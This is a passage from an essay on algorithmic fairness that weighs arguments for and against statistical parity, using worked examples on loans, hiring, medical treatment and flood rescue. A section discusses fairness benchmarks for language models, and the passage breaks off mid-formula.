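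The most defensible reply is that the groups may differ a little, but by much less than the records show. WAE allows a small difference, and even when the true difference is larger than WAE allows, parity can be closer to the truth than the records. If the true gap between A and B is 0.05 and the recorded gap is 0.20, equal selection rates misstate the true gap by 0.05, while decisions that follow the records misstate it by 0.15. Parity is closer whenever the true gap is between zero and half the recorded gap. A supporter who argues this way doesn't have to show that the groups are equal, but does have to estimate how much of the recorded gap is real.

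## The view that the records can be trusted, and its objections to parity

Some people estimate that nearly all of a recorded gap is real. A bank's own files, for example, show fairly directly who repaid a loan. On this view, the bank should judge applicants by the best evidence it has about repayment. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another are good risks, the bank should expect to approve the groups at different rates, and that difference doesn't indicate a fault in its decisions.

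People can hold this view without thinking the difference is natural or just. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that when a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, it may be best to keep the prediction and change something else, such as the tax code, the criminal justice system or the way officials act on the prediction.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes parity as "too weak" because unfair systems can satisfy it, and "too strong" because fair systems can violate it. Adding a further requirement can address the first objection, but if the second is correct, parity is sometimes the wrong thing to require.

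### Unfair systems that satisfy parity

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of unfair systems with equal selection rates. In one, an employer wants talented people and looks for them among economists. In the majority's culture, the most talented students go into finance and the less talented into engineering, while in the minority's culture the reverse is true. Suppose each group has 1,000 graduates, of whom 100 are talented and 200 studied economics. In the majority, 80 of the talented graduates studied economics, but in the minority only 20 did. An employer who hires every economist takes 200 people from each group, which satisfies parity, but misses 80 of the minority's 100 talented graduates.

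The employer could make the same mistake without any parity rule. Dwork and colleagues attribute the errors to ignoring group membership. The example is also a problem for someone who trusts the records, because the same degree indicates different things in the two groups, and an employer who treats it the same in both chooses badly.

Another example is the firm, described earlier, that picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will seem to justify later discrimination. In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examined the arguments of Dwork et al. and Hardt et al. and found the case against parity "rather weak". He replied, in part, that people can manipulate equalized odds and sufficiency too.

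This could happen under equalized odds in the running example. Suppose a firm selects half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, taking the 300 strongest of them from group A and the 200 weakest of them from group B. The true positive rate is 50 percent and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so equalized odds holds. When the firm later compares its recruits, those from B will look worse.

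In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), who oppose parity, illustrate sufficiency with a bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers. The bank can base its risk scores on neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants within each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky neighbourhoods.

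Räz shows that parity isn't the only criterion open to manipulation, but parity is still easier to manipulate than equalized odds. A firm that rejects every qualified member of B can satisfy parity while accepting every qualified member of A, but to satisfy equalized odds it would have to reject every qualified member of A as well.

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly to prevent such abuses. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proved that it doesn't always do so. Individual fairness stops a rule from moving similar people far apart, but the rule can still reverse their order. Suppose an employer starts with fair scores, and most members of one group score between 50 and 60. The employer flips the scores in that range, so that 52 becomes 48 and 58 becomes 42, and subtracts 20 points from every score above 60. No two people end up further apart than they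 were, yet the weaker candidates in that range now outrank the stronger ones. Someone who scored 65 also now ties with someone who scored 45, so the method works only for an employer willing to mistreat people outside the group too.

Räz also points out that group criteria can prevent some manipulations that individual fairness allows. If an employer lowers every score by ten points and keeps the same cutoff, the distances between people stay the same. But a group whose members mostly scored just above the cutoff loses most of its places, and comparing selection rates would reveal this.

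In the remaining example from Dwork and colleagues, an advertiser shows an ad to members of one group who are likely to want the product and to members of another who are very unlikely to. If 1,000 people in each group see the ad, and 40 percent of those in the first group but only 1 percent of those in the second respond, the advertiser satisfies parity but gains 400 customers from one group and 10 from the other. Hardt's blog post *approaching fairness* (2016) describes a luxury hotel chain that offers a promotion to wealthy white people and to less affluent Black people, who are unlikely to visit.

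An auditor could respond by comparing bookings, or by comparing selection rates within each income band. But the number of possible subsets grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of people in either of our groups. Equalized odds has the same problem, because it also compares whole groups. Räz mentions work by Kearns and colleagues that checks a large collection of subgroups, as a compromise between group and individual fairness.

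In each of these examples, the decision-maker chose the wrong people within a group and could have chosen better ones while keeping selection rates equal. The examples show that parity is insufficient, but they give no reason to want unequal rates. Dwork and colleagues' own method of fair affirmative action keeps parity and adds a requirement about who gets selected.

### The perfect predictor

Hardt, Price and Srebro's objection that parity rules out even a perfect predictor is more serious, because it is meant to show that a fair system can violate parity. In his blog post, Hardt made this objection under a heading that said demographic parity "cripples machine learning".

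A perfect predictor violates parity whenever base rates differ. On this view, nobody has grounds to call such a predictor unfair, because it makes no mistakes about anyone. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists the related complaints that parity is not meritocratic, reduces efficiency and may discriminate against qualified candidates. In the running example, the last complaint applies to the 100 qualified members of A whom a decision-maker turns away to select 500 from each group.

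The arithmetic is correct, so any reply has to dispute the claim that nobody could call a perfect predictor unfair. A system can predict the recorded outcome perfectly and still be wrong about the quality that matters. In the health-care study, for example, a perfect predictor of medical costs would still have been wrong about need. This reply fails where the records are accurate, which is the case the objectors have in mind.

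A second reply is that even if the records are accurate, it matters how the difference between groups arose. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) limits the objection to cases where the link between group and outcome is "unobjectionable". If one group repays loans less often because a government seized its property a generation ago, even a perfect predictor of repayment passes the effects of the seizure on to the next generation. The objection therefore requires both that the records are accurate and that the link is morally unobjectionable.

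Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, report Räz's finding that more accurate prediction does not always bring a system closer to equalized odds, even though perfect prediction satisfies it. Suppose a bank accepts 70 percent of good borrowers and 30 percent of bad ones in both groups. It then buys better data about group A only, and now accepts 90 percent of A's good borrowers and 10 percent of its bad ones. If the groups are the same size, the bank's overall accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, but the two groups' error rates, which used to match, are now 20 points apart.

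Demanding parity is a mistake when the decision-maker is predicting the right outcome, has measured it accurately and has no reason to object to the difference between the groups. If any of these conditions fails, even a perfect predictor might be unfair.

### What only parity can detect

Räz defended parity against objections and also argued that it plays a distinctive role in thinking about fairness, partly because of the same fact about perfect predictors. He calls equalized odds and sufficiency "conservative" because a system that predicts the recorded outcomes perfectly always satisfies both, whatever those outcomes are. Parity is non-conservative, which *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) explains as forcing a change in the status quo.

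Hertweck and Räz make the contrast exact. They measure how far a system violates each criterion by mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Knowing someone's group reveals nothing about the decision if parity holds, so the violation of parity is then zero. They prove a formula for equalized odds and another for sufficiency, and subtracting one from the other gives

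sufficiency violation = equalized odds violation − parity violation + legacy

The legacy is the mutual information between group and outcome. It describes the world before the decision-maker acts, so changing the predictor cannot alter it.

A perfect predictor violates neither sufficiency nor equalized odds, so its parity violation equals the legacy. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, the legacy is about 0.03 bits, where 1 bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a predictor satisfies parity, its violation of sufficiency is at least as large as the legacy. So when a decision-maker removes the inherited difference from the decisions, people who receive the same decision have different outcome rates in different groups.

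Anyone who thinks the existing distribution of outcomes is unjust needs a criterion that decisions can fail even if they reproduce that distribution exactly, and parity is the only one of the three that qualifies. This is a good reason to keep parity available, but it doesn't justify imposing it, because an arbitrary rule, such as reserving every place for people born in March, would also change the distribution. A supporter of parity still has to explain why the existing distribution is unjust and why equal selection rates would be a suitable remedy.

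A predictor can partly satisfy more than one criterion, and Räz also considered how to balance them. In experiments on three standard datasets, Hertweck and Räz found that training a predictor to come closer to parity also brought it closer to equalized odds, and that training it for equalized odds also brought it closer to parity. Training for sufficiency did not improve equalized odds.

### One threshold for everyone

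Corbett-Davies and Goel offer an alternative to all these criteria. A decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then choose an acceptable level of risk and apply it to everyone. Two equally risky people get the same decision, whatever their groups.

The threshold comes from the costs and benefits of the decision. If a repaid loan earns a bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4, lending is profitable on average whenever the chance of default is below 20 percent. Suppose parity required a threshold of 15 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B. The bank would then refuse someone in A with a risk of 18 percent, even though it could expect to gain 0.10 units from the loan. It would lend to someone in B with a risk of 29 percent, even though it could expect to lose 0.45 units. A default might also hurt the borrower, so the policy could harm members of both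 groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that decisions can take group membership into account, since it can improve the estimate of risk, but they keep the threshold the same for every group. They note that women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime in future than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate risk assessment tools for women for this reason.

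A single threshold is only as fair as the estimates behind it. Suppose the scores for group A are perfect, but the bank has so little information about group B that it gives everyone in B the group's average chance of being qualified, 0.40. If it selects everyone above 0.50, it takes the 600 qualified people in A and none of the 400 in B, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same. An auditor who compared selection rates would notice the problem, but parity wouldn't solve it because the bank would have to pick people from B at random. The solution is better information about B. Corbett-Davies and Goel would agree, because they insist that risk scores should capture differences between individuals as well as possible.

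They also accept that arrest records may be biased against Black defendants, particularly for minor drug offences. They say there is no easy solution, and suggest predicting outcomes less vulnerable to this bias, such as arrests for violent crime. However, Fogliato and colleagues found distortions in those records too.

They also don't think a single threshold is always best. A lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups, and a college might admit a more varied class because every student benefits from it. These exceptions weaken the case against group-specific thresholds, which are a common way to achieve parity. But parity requires the thresholds that equalize selection rates, and someone who wants to spread wealth or diversify a college still has to show that equal rates serve that aim better than other thresholds would.

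### People, coins and rooms

Hedden tests whether statistical criteria are necessary for fairness by describing a predictor meant to be indisputably fair. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor predicts that a person's coin will land heads if its label is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do better.

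Suppose the coins fall like this, and the share of heads in each set matches the labels:

| Room | People and labels | Coins that land heads | Predicted heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| B | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The rooms have equal base rates, but the predictor violates parity because it predicts heads for 60 percent of room A and 50 percent of room B. Its false positive rate is 30 percent in A and 40 percent in B, and its false negative rate is 10 percent in A and 40 percent in B. Hedden examines eleven criteria and finds that the predictor violates all except calibration within groups.

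The differences arise because most people in room A have coins that clearly favour one side, while everyone in room B has a coin close to 0.5. Error rates and selection rates depend on how each group is spread around the cutoff, as well as on how the predictor treats people at the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality and use it to argue against comparing error rates.

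The thought experiment adds to the perfect-predictor objection to parity, which applies only when base rates differ. Here they are equal, and parity still fails. Whether this weakens the link between parity and "we're all equal" (WAE) depends on what the rooms are supposed to be equal in. The rooms are identical if the construct is whether a coin lands heads, but quite different, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.22, if it is the coin's chance of landing heads, which is what the predictor uses. Had the rooms contained the same mixture of coins, the predictor would have selected coins from both at the same rate at any cutoff. The example is therefore consistent with the claim that parity suits groups with the same distribution of the relevant quality, but it refutes the simpler idea that equal base rates are enough.

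The gap in the coin example also doesn't consistently favour one room. If an organiser gave a prize to everyone whose coin was labelled above 0.3, all 20 people in room B would win, but only 12 in room A would.

Hedden acknowledges that rooms differ from real groups. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect what coins people get, whereas race and gender affect people's lives in ways that influence a predictor's results. He also thinks that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk. But a single fair predictor that violates parity is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require it. A supporter can still defend parity for particular groups and decisions, for reasons that don't apply to randomly assigned rooms. Hedden also allows that a violation may be some evidence of unfairness, and that a decision-maker may respond to injustice by using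 different thresholds for different groups.

### Should language models treat groups differently?

Hedden briefly considers coins without labels. If everyone in room A has a coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time, and everyone in room B has one that lands heads 30 percent of the time, a calibrated prediction has to depend on the room. Predictions in this case can't be both calibrated and blind to groups, and Hedden would be inclined to give up the blindness first.

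Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They think a fair model must sometimes distinguish between groups, an ability they call difference awareness. An American clothing shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and a synagogue may be allowed to consider only Jewish candidates for executive director. A model that gives the same answer for every group gets questions about such cases wrong.

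Most existing tests would not detect the mistake. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. They also wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them the same. Some questions are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Others depend on values, such as which of two insulting assumptions is more harmful.

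They tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which looked fairest on two popular benchmarks, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to distinguish between groups where they should not.

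*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. In tests of ten models on four benchmarks, performance improved significantly when the model had to identify these differences before making a decision. This supports the explanation, although an extra reasoning step might also help for other reasons.

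Tests of equal outputs can still be useful despite these results. The questions in DiscrimEval, a popular benchmark, are about whether a person should get a loan or a job, and only the person's age, gender or race varies. The groups are equal in every other respect by design, so WAE is true for any decision to which age, gender and race are irrelevant, and a gap in the rate of favourable answers is good evidence of bias. The same kind of test is misleading when group membership changes the correct answer, as it does for a question about who is subject to the American military draft.

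Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values behind some of their questions, so a low score on those can reflect a moral disagreement rather than an inability to see differences. One set of questions is about whether more effort should go into recruiting members of particular groups into an occupation, and the answers scored as correct favour some underrepresented groups. Someone who trusts the records and wants one threshold for everyone might dispute those answers, while a supporter of parity might welcome them, because achieving equal selection rates among real applicants often requires treating groups differently.

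## The view that parity answers injustice, even between unequal groups

One reason to treat groups differently is that they would be alike if society had treated them fairly. Someone who reasons this way can accept that the records are accurate and that 600 people in group A but only 400 in group B are qualified. They claim that injustice produced the difference, perhaps through worse schools for group B, and that a decision-maker who selects 600 people from A and 400 from B passes the injustice on.

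This view is the policy reading of "we're all equal" (WAE), which the 2016 paper allowed alongside the factual reading. Defending it requires an account of which differences are unjust and a reason to think that equal selection rates are a suitable response. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) stated the view as a precise rule and argued that the rule is false.

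### Potential, ability and life's bias

Hertweck and coauthors think the construct space of the 2016 framework merges the potential people are born with and the abilities they have by the time they are assessed. Suppose a company is hiring salespeople. Some applicants were born with a disposition, such as extroversion, that could make them good at selling. How well they can sell when they apply also depends on their families, their schools and whether they could afford an unpaid internship.

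The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished native endowments from realised abilities in much the same way. Following Rawls, Hertweck and colleagues add a "potential space" before the construct space, which they keep for realised ability. They place potential at conception because social conditions already affect a fetus.

A person therefore passes through four stages: potential, ability, record and decision. Measurement bias can enter between ability and record. Hertweck and colleagues use "life's bias" as a neutral term for the influences between potential and ability, which can be just or unjust.

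WAE splits into two assumptions. Equal potential means the groups start with the same distribution of potential, and equal ability means they have the same distribution of ability when the decision-maker meets them. A person can accept both, either or neither. For example, someone may think that two groups are born alike but that poverty has kept one from learning to sell. That person accepts equal potential and rejects equal ability.

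### Two explanations for the same loan records

Reuben Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes a bank whose files show that men have repaid loans more reliably than women. One explanation is measurement bias, in which the repayment records are inaccurate because clerks were more lenient with men who paid late. Another is life's bias, in which repayment really is harder for women because they are more likely to be single parents, whose expenses are harder to predict.

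Both explanations can produce the same files. Suppose group A consists of 1,000 men and group B of 1,000 women, and "qualified" means able to repay on time. Each cell gives the number of men and then of women:

| Explanation | Able to repay under fair conditions | Able to repay now | Good record in the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient clerks | 400, 400 | 400, 400 | 600, 400 |
| Single parenthood | 600, 600 | 600, 400 | 600, 400 |
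| Some of each | 500, 500 | 500, 400 | 600, 400 |

In Binns's example, the bank decides that neither explanation should count against future women applicants. It could then either equalize selection rates or adjust individual women's files before comparing them with men's.

If lenient clerks caused the whole gap, the bank loses nothing by lending to men and women at the same rate. But if single parenthood caused it, equal rates mean lending to more women who miss payments, which costs the bank money and may hurt the women too.

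The bank may be able to find out which explanation is right. Hertweck and Heitz (2021) point out in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* that if clerks have favoured men, women will repay more often than men with the same credit history. Single parenthood alone need not produce that pattern. The check works only if the clerks treat the new loans even-handedly.

It is less obvious why a bank should have to help remedy an injustice it did not cause. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses an answer from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who thinks that relying on evidence shaped by an earlier injustice compounds the original wrong. For example, unjust housing policies and economic exclusion affect where crime occurs, so on this view police who use crime data to plan patrols add a second injustice to the first.

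The paper objects that, by the same argument, it would be wrong to use an algorithm that processes video. If exclusion drove someone to steal, footage of the theft is also partly a product of injustice, but few people would want a court to ignore it. So using evidence can't be wrong merely because injustice helped produce it. Someone who wants the bank to disregard the effects of single parenthood has to explain why a repayment record is different from the footage.

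### How the rule develops

Hertweck and colleagues start from the rule they find in the 2016 paper:

*Use parity if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups have equal ability.*

The bank should then use parity if lenient clerks explain the gap, but not if single parenthood does.

They argue that the reasons behind this rule are mathematical, although words such as "fairness" make them sound moral. In the 2016 paper, a process is fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. But two people can be far apart in ability because an injustice held one of them back, and the definition doesn't explain why their present abilities should determine how a bank or college treats them.

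To give the rule a moral basis, Hertweck and colleagues explain why measurement bias is wrong. Their main reason is that people should not be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for. A woman has no control over whether clerks are lenient with men, and little control over the social arrangements that leave most single parenting to women, so the same reason seems to apply to life's bias. This suggests a broader rule, under which parity is right if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is measurement bias or life's bias.

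Someone who thinks decisions should reward merit, however people came by it, can accept parity in the case of the lenient clerks but reject it in the case of single parenthood. Hertweck and colleagues mention another objection to measurement bias, that it rewards people of equal merit unequally. That objection doesn't apply to life's bias, which changes how much merit people actually have.

The broader rule also covers too much, since some of the influences between potential and ability may be unobjectionable. The final version is:

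*Use parity if and only if the groups have equal potential, and there is measurement bias or unjust life's bias.*

Hertweck and colleagues call the combination of equal potential and unjust life's bias "we're all equal but there is injustice". When the records are accurate, the final rule calls for parity in exactly this situation.

One weakness of the rule is that it is all or nothing. If the difference in single parenthood in the last row of the table came entirely from choices nobody objects to, the bank would have nothing to correct in half of the gap in the files. But the rule would still require full parity, because the groups have equal potential and there is some measurement bias. Hertweck and colleagues set measurement bias aside before they test the rule, so they do not address this problem.

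### Which differences are unjust

To apply the rule, a decision-maker needs a theory of justice to determine which inequalities are unjust, and these theories differ. Luck egalitarians, such as G. A. Cohen, think an inequality is unjust if the people who suffer from it are not responsible for it and institutions could have prevented or redressed it. This includes inequalities that come from natural talent, which nobody earns. Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, as long as the class someone was born into does not influence them and institutions give the least advantaged the best prospects they can have.

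If two people have had the same education and one earns more because of a natural gift for selling, a luck egalitarian sees an injustice and a follower of Rawls may not. Both would object if poverty had kept one of them from learning to sell. Hertweck and colleagues think present American society would count as very unjust under both theories, so the choice between them often makes no practical difference.

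What people count as unjust can affect whether they have a reason to want parity. Parents who read bedtime stories to their children may raise the children's IQ, and some philosophers hold that this is never unjust, even if reading to children is more common in some cultures than in others. A luck egalitarian can answer that children don't choose whether their parents read to them. If early reading explains why one group does better on an employer's test, the luck egalitarian has a reason to want parity, but someone who sees no injustice in bedtime stories does not.

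Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's own choices. But Hertweck and colleagues doubt that free choice alone could make two large groups with equal potential differ in ability. If members of one group tend to choose differently, something they did not choose probably explains why. On this view, nearly every difference between groups with equal potential is unjust, so luck egalitarians can argue for parity in a very wide range of cases.

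People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether the bank should equalize its rates. Roemer, whose work on equality of opportunity influenced the 2016 paper, proposed that each society decide democratically what its members are responsible for.

### A disease caused by pollution

Hertweck and colleagues test the final rule with two invented cases that assume accurate records. In the first, life's bias is present and unjust, but parity would be wrong.

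Two groups, green and orange, have the same natural risk of a congenital disorder that causes great pain and shortens life. The risk rises if a mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. Discrimination has kept many green mothers poor, so more of them live near the chemical factories that emit these pollutants. An expensive therapy during pregnancy cures the disorder but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month. Doctors have a test that predicts perfectly which children will have the disorder.

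Suppose the test identifies 30 of every 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 of every 1,000 orange ones. If doctors treat exactly these, the treatment rates are 3 percent and 1 percent, which violates parity. The doctors have three obvious ways to restore it:

| Treated in each group | Sick green children left untreated | Healthy orange children given migraines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
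| 30 | 0 | 20 |

Under the accurate policy, every sick child gets the cure and every healthy child avoids the migraines. Nobody has a reason to want a different decision, so Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has a claim against the policy. This is a stronger argument than the utilitarian complaint that parity lowers the total benefit. Utilitarians will sometimes sacrifice one person to benefit others, which many people reject, but any departure from the accurate policy, including one made for parity, harms somebody without benefiting anyone.

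One can object that parity is meant for things everybody wants, such as jobs and loans, and not for a therapy that harms most people. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the usual examples differ less from such a therapy than they seem to. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse record.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't mention that the case is also unusual because there is enough therapy for everyone who needs it. A college with 1,000 places has to turn some applicants away, so somebody always has a reason to prefer a different policy, and the argument from claims cannot begin. As the authors say, one counterexample refutes a rule that is supposed to hold everywhere, but this one leaves open whether the rule works when places are scarce.

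The case also shows a problem with treating people as if society had been fair to them. Without the discrimination, green and orange children would need the therapy equally often. Doctors who acted as if this were so would leave some victims of pollution untreated. When an injustice increases a group's needs, its members should get more than an equal share, as in the health-care study, where Black patients were sicker than white patients.

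Hertweck and Heitz revised their condition to account for the case. They suggest that parity might make sense if unjust circumstances caused the difference between the groups and would lead to unjust decisions, and if enforcing parity at least does not harm the already underprivileged group. This rules out treating only 10 or 20 pregnancies in each group. It still permits treating 30, which gives migraines to 20 healthy orange children and helps no one. The condition should therefore also protect the better-off group from pointless harm.

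### Rescue after a flood

In the other case, parity seems right even though no injustice has occurred. A flood has struck a crowded city and its thinly populated suburbs. Most orange people live in the city and most green people in the suburbs. An algorithm decides where to send rescue drones, and a drone is much more likely to save someone in the city. If the algorithm tries to save as many lives as possible, an orange person might be ten times as likely to be rescued as a green person.

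Hertweck and colleagues also consider a case that meets none of the conditions in their rule. The groups may have been born with different inclinations to live in cities, and nobody pressured them to live where they do. They separated because each had a slight, innocent preference for neighbours from its own group, which the economist Thomas Schelling showed can be enough to produce segregation. Hertweck and colleagues still think the green group has a complaint, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody should have a worse chance of survival for living in a suburb.

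The obvious objection is that more people will die under parity. Suppose 1,000 people in each group are stranded, the drones can make 120 flights, and a flight saves five people in the city but only one in the suburbs. Sending every drone to the city saves 600 people, all of them orange. Equal rescue rates require 20 flights to the city and 100 to the suburbs, which save 100 people from each group, or 400 fewer people in total.

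In reply, the paper argues that the number of lives saved is a matter of efficiency, which an ethical policy has to balance against fairness. The best algorithm would fall somewhere between the two extremes. The paper rightly concedes that this case is less robust than the one about the disease. Nobody has any reason to want parity in the disease case, whereas people have strong reasons for and against it in the flood, and even the paper doesn't favor enforcing it fully there.

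The balance they recommend also fits a weaker principle. If each area got 60 flights, the drones would save 300 orange and 60 green people. Someone could approve of this because it gives the suburbs a real chance, without thinking the two groups should have equal chances.

If the case succeeds, it shows that parity can be right without any injustice, but not that parity can be right when WAE is false. The stranded people all need rescue equally, so if the decision should be based on need, the groups are equal in the construct. The dispute with someone who wants to save the most lives is then about whether the algorithm should go by need or by the chance of a successful rescue.

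### Parity as equality of opportunity

The flood case takes its inspiration from a theory that starts with what people deserve. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, divide a person's characteristics into those that can justify unequal results and those that cannot, such as race or family background. They write d for the benefit a person ought to receive, given only the characteristics that can justify inequality, and a for the benefit the person actually receives. The person's advantage is

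u = a − d

Heidari and coauthors take from Rawls the idea that people who deserve the same should have the same prospects, whatever their background. In their version, people with the same d must have the same distribution of u in every group.

Statistical parity follows from two further assumptions. The first is that everyone deserves the same, so d is 1 for all. The second is that the benefit is the favourable decision itself, so a is 1 for those who get it and 0 for those who don't. Advantage is then 0 for everyone selected and −1 for everyone rejected. Since all members of a group have the same d, the condition compares whole groups, and it holds only if the same share of each group is selected.

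If d instead equals the recorded outcome, the same condition compares qualified people only with each other, and unqualified people only with each other, which gives equalized odds. Heidari and colleagues conclude from this that conflicting fairness criteria rest on different views of what people deserve. They argue that usually at most one of these views is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want two criteria at once.

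The assumption that everyone deserves the same is reasonable for flood victims and much harder to accept for job applicants, but a weaker assumption is enough to justify parity. Suppose individuals deserve different things, but each group of 1,000 contains the same number of deserving people, say 600. If a company selects 90 percent of the deserving and 10 percent of the others in each group, it selects 580 people from each. Equal opportunity therefore produces parity when the groups are equally deserving. The assumption of equal groups plays nearly the same role here as WAE did in 2016, with desert as the construct.

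Heidari and colleagues' example for parity does not fit their derivation. They describe an invasive medical examination that benefits people who have a disease and harms people who do not. People then benefit from being examined if they are ill and from being left alone if they are well, so the second assumption fails. If one group has the disease more often, doctors who examine everyone who is ill and no one else give everyone the full benefit but still violate parity, as in the case of the polluted neighbourhoods.

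Heidari and colleagues also illustrate Roemer's luck egalitarian version of equal opportunity with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian version, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. Roemer instead compares people with others in the same circumstances. If women find it harder to get an education, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex. Bob may then end up with a worse job than Alice, even though they have the same education.

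If people at the same rank within their groups have the same chance of a job, the two groups have equal hiring rates, because each rank makes up the same share of both groups. Roemer's version therefore supports parity without assuming that everyone deserves the same. Feldman and colleagues' method of repairing scores also compares people by rank, but they justified it on the grounds that they distrusted the scores. Roemer's reason applies even if the years of education are recorded accurately.

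All these versions need somebody to separate the causes that can justify inequality from those that cannot. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for generative AI, uses a later form of the theory called Fair Equality of Chances. It points out that an observed distribution doesn't show how much of the inequality comes from each kind of cause. A bank that knows 400 women and 600 men can repay still doesn't know how much of the difference to disregard.

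### Deciding as if the world were fair

Another approach is to describe a fair world and make decisions as if people lived in it. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, begin with Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. They argue that society has to decide what makes people equal for a given purpose. If it decides that ethnicity must not count, they think it should usually also disregard the consequences of ethnicity, such as a worse education.

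This leads them to a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other characteristics. A judge who would normally consider a defendant's probability of reoffending should instead consider what that probability would be in the FiND world.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) explains that outcomes in the FiND world have the same distribution in every group. Base rates are therefore equal, and the usual conflicts between fairness criteria disappear. *Privilege Scores* (2025) reports that several notions of group and individual fairness hold there at the same time. But they hold because the FiND world is defined to have equal groups. The method assumes WAE about an imagined world and doesn't show that real groups are alike.

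Nobody has data from the FiND world, so engineers have to approximate it by "warping" real data. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) sets out a method with four steps:

1. Define the distribution of characteristics and outcomes that the fair world would have.
2. Estimate it from real data, with the help of a diagram of what causes what.
3. Train a model on the warped data.
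4. Warp each new person's data in the same way before making a prediction.

The warping preserves each person's rank. For example, a non-white defendant at the 5th percentile for previous offences, among non-white people of the same age, gets the number of offences at the 5th percentile among white people of that age. As with Feldman and colleagues' repair, the result is only as good as the ranks within each group. It also depends on the causal diagram, and people who disagree about how ethnicity affects arrests and education will draw different diagrams.

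Bothmann and colleagues distinguish their idea from counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if the person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. That comparison changes the person's group while keeping the real effects of group membership, whereas the FiND world removes those effects without changing the person's group.

They remove all of these effects because they think current laws require it, whereas other researchers would remove only the effects they consider unfair. For example, if belonging to a culture leads parents to read more bedtime stories, the FiND world corrects for the results, even if nobody thinks the reading is unjust.

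Using the FiND world also leads to the wrong answer about the polluted neighbourhoods if doctors treat group membership as protected there. Green children would be ill less often in a world without the effects of discrimination than they are in the actual world, where doctors have to treat them. Bothmann and colleagues can avoid this result because they let society decide which attributes to protect for each task. The decision-maker then has to judge when the imagined world is a suitable guide, and the rule about unjust life's bias was meant to answer nearly the same question.

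Warping the data also leaves the real world unchanged. Binns ends by asking how people might change unjust structures directly, instead of "papering over them by tinkering with the model". Affordable childcare might do more for the women in the loan example than correcting the bank's algorithm, although a woman applying for a loan today cannot wait for it.

### Benefits instead of selections

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi concluded from their counterexamples that knowing what caused a difference between groups is not enough to decide whether parity is right, and suggested looking at how decisions distribute benefit. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) developed this suggestion in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. They asked how much each decision helps or harms the people it affects, which groups to compare, whether some people have a stronger claim than others,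 and what distribution would be just.

Statistical parity is provably the same as equal average benefit between groups if a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone, whatever their group and whether or not they are qualified, and if nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. These are strong conditions. Loans, for example, don't meet the first, because a loan is worth less to someone who will default on it than to someone who will repay.

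Their main example is a cancer drug with side effects that are more common in a minority group, because the clinical trials did not represent it well. They measure harm in disability-adjusted life years, where 1 is the loss of a year of full health. An untreated patient loses 0.4, a treated patient without side effects loses nothing, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. If p is the chance of having no side effects, treatment is worthwhile for a patient when

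0.8 × (1 − p) < 0.4

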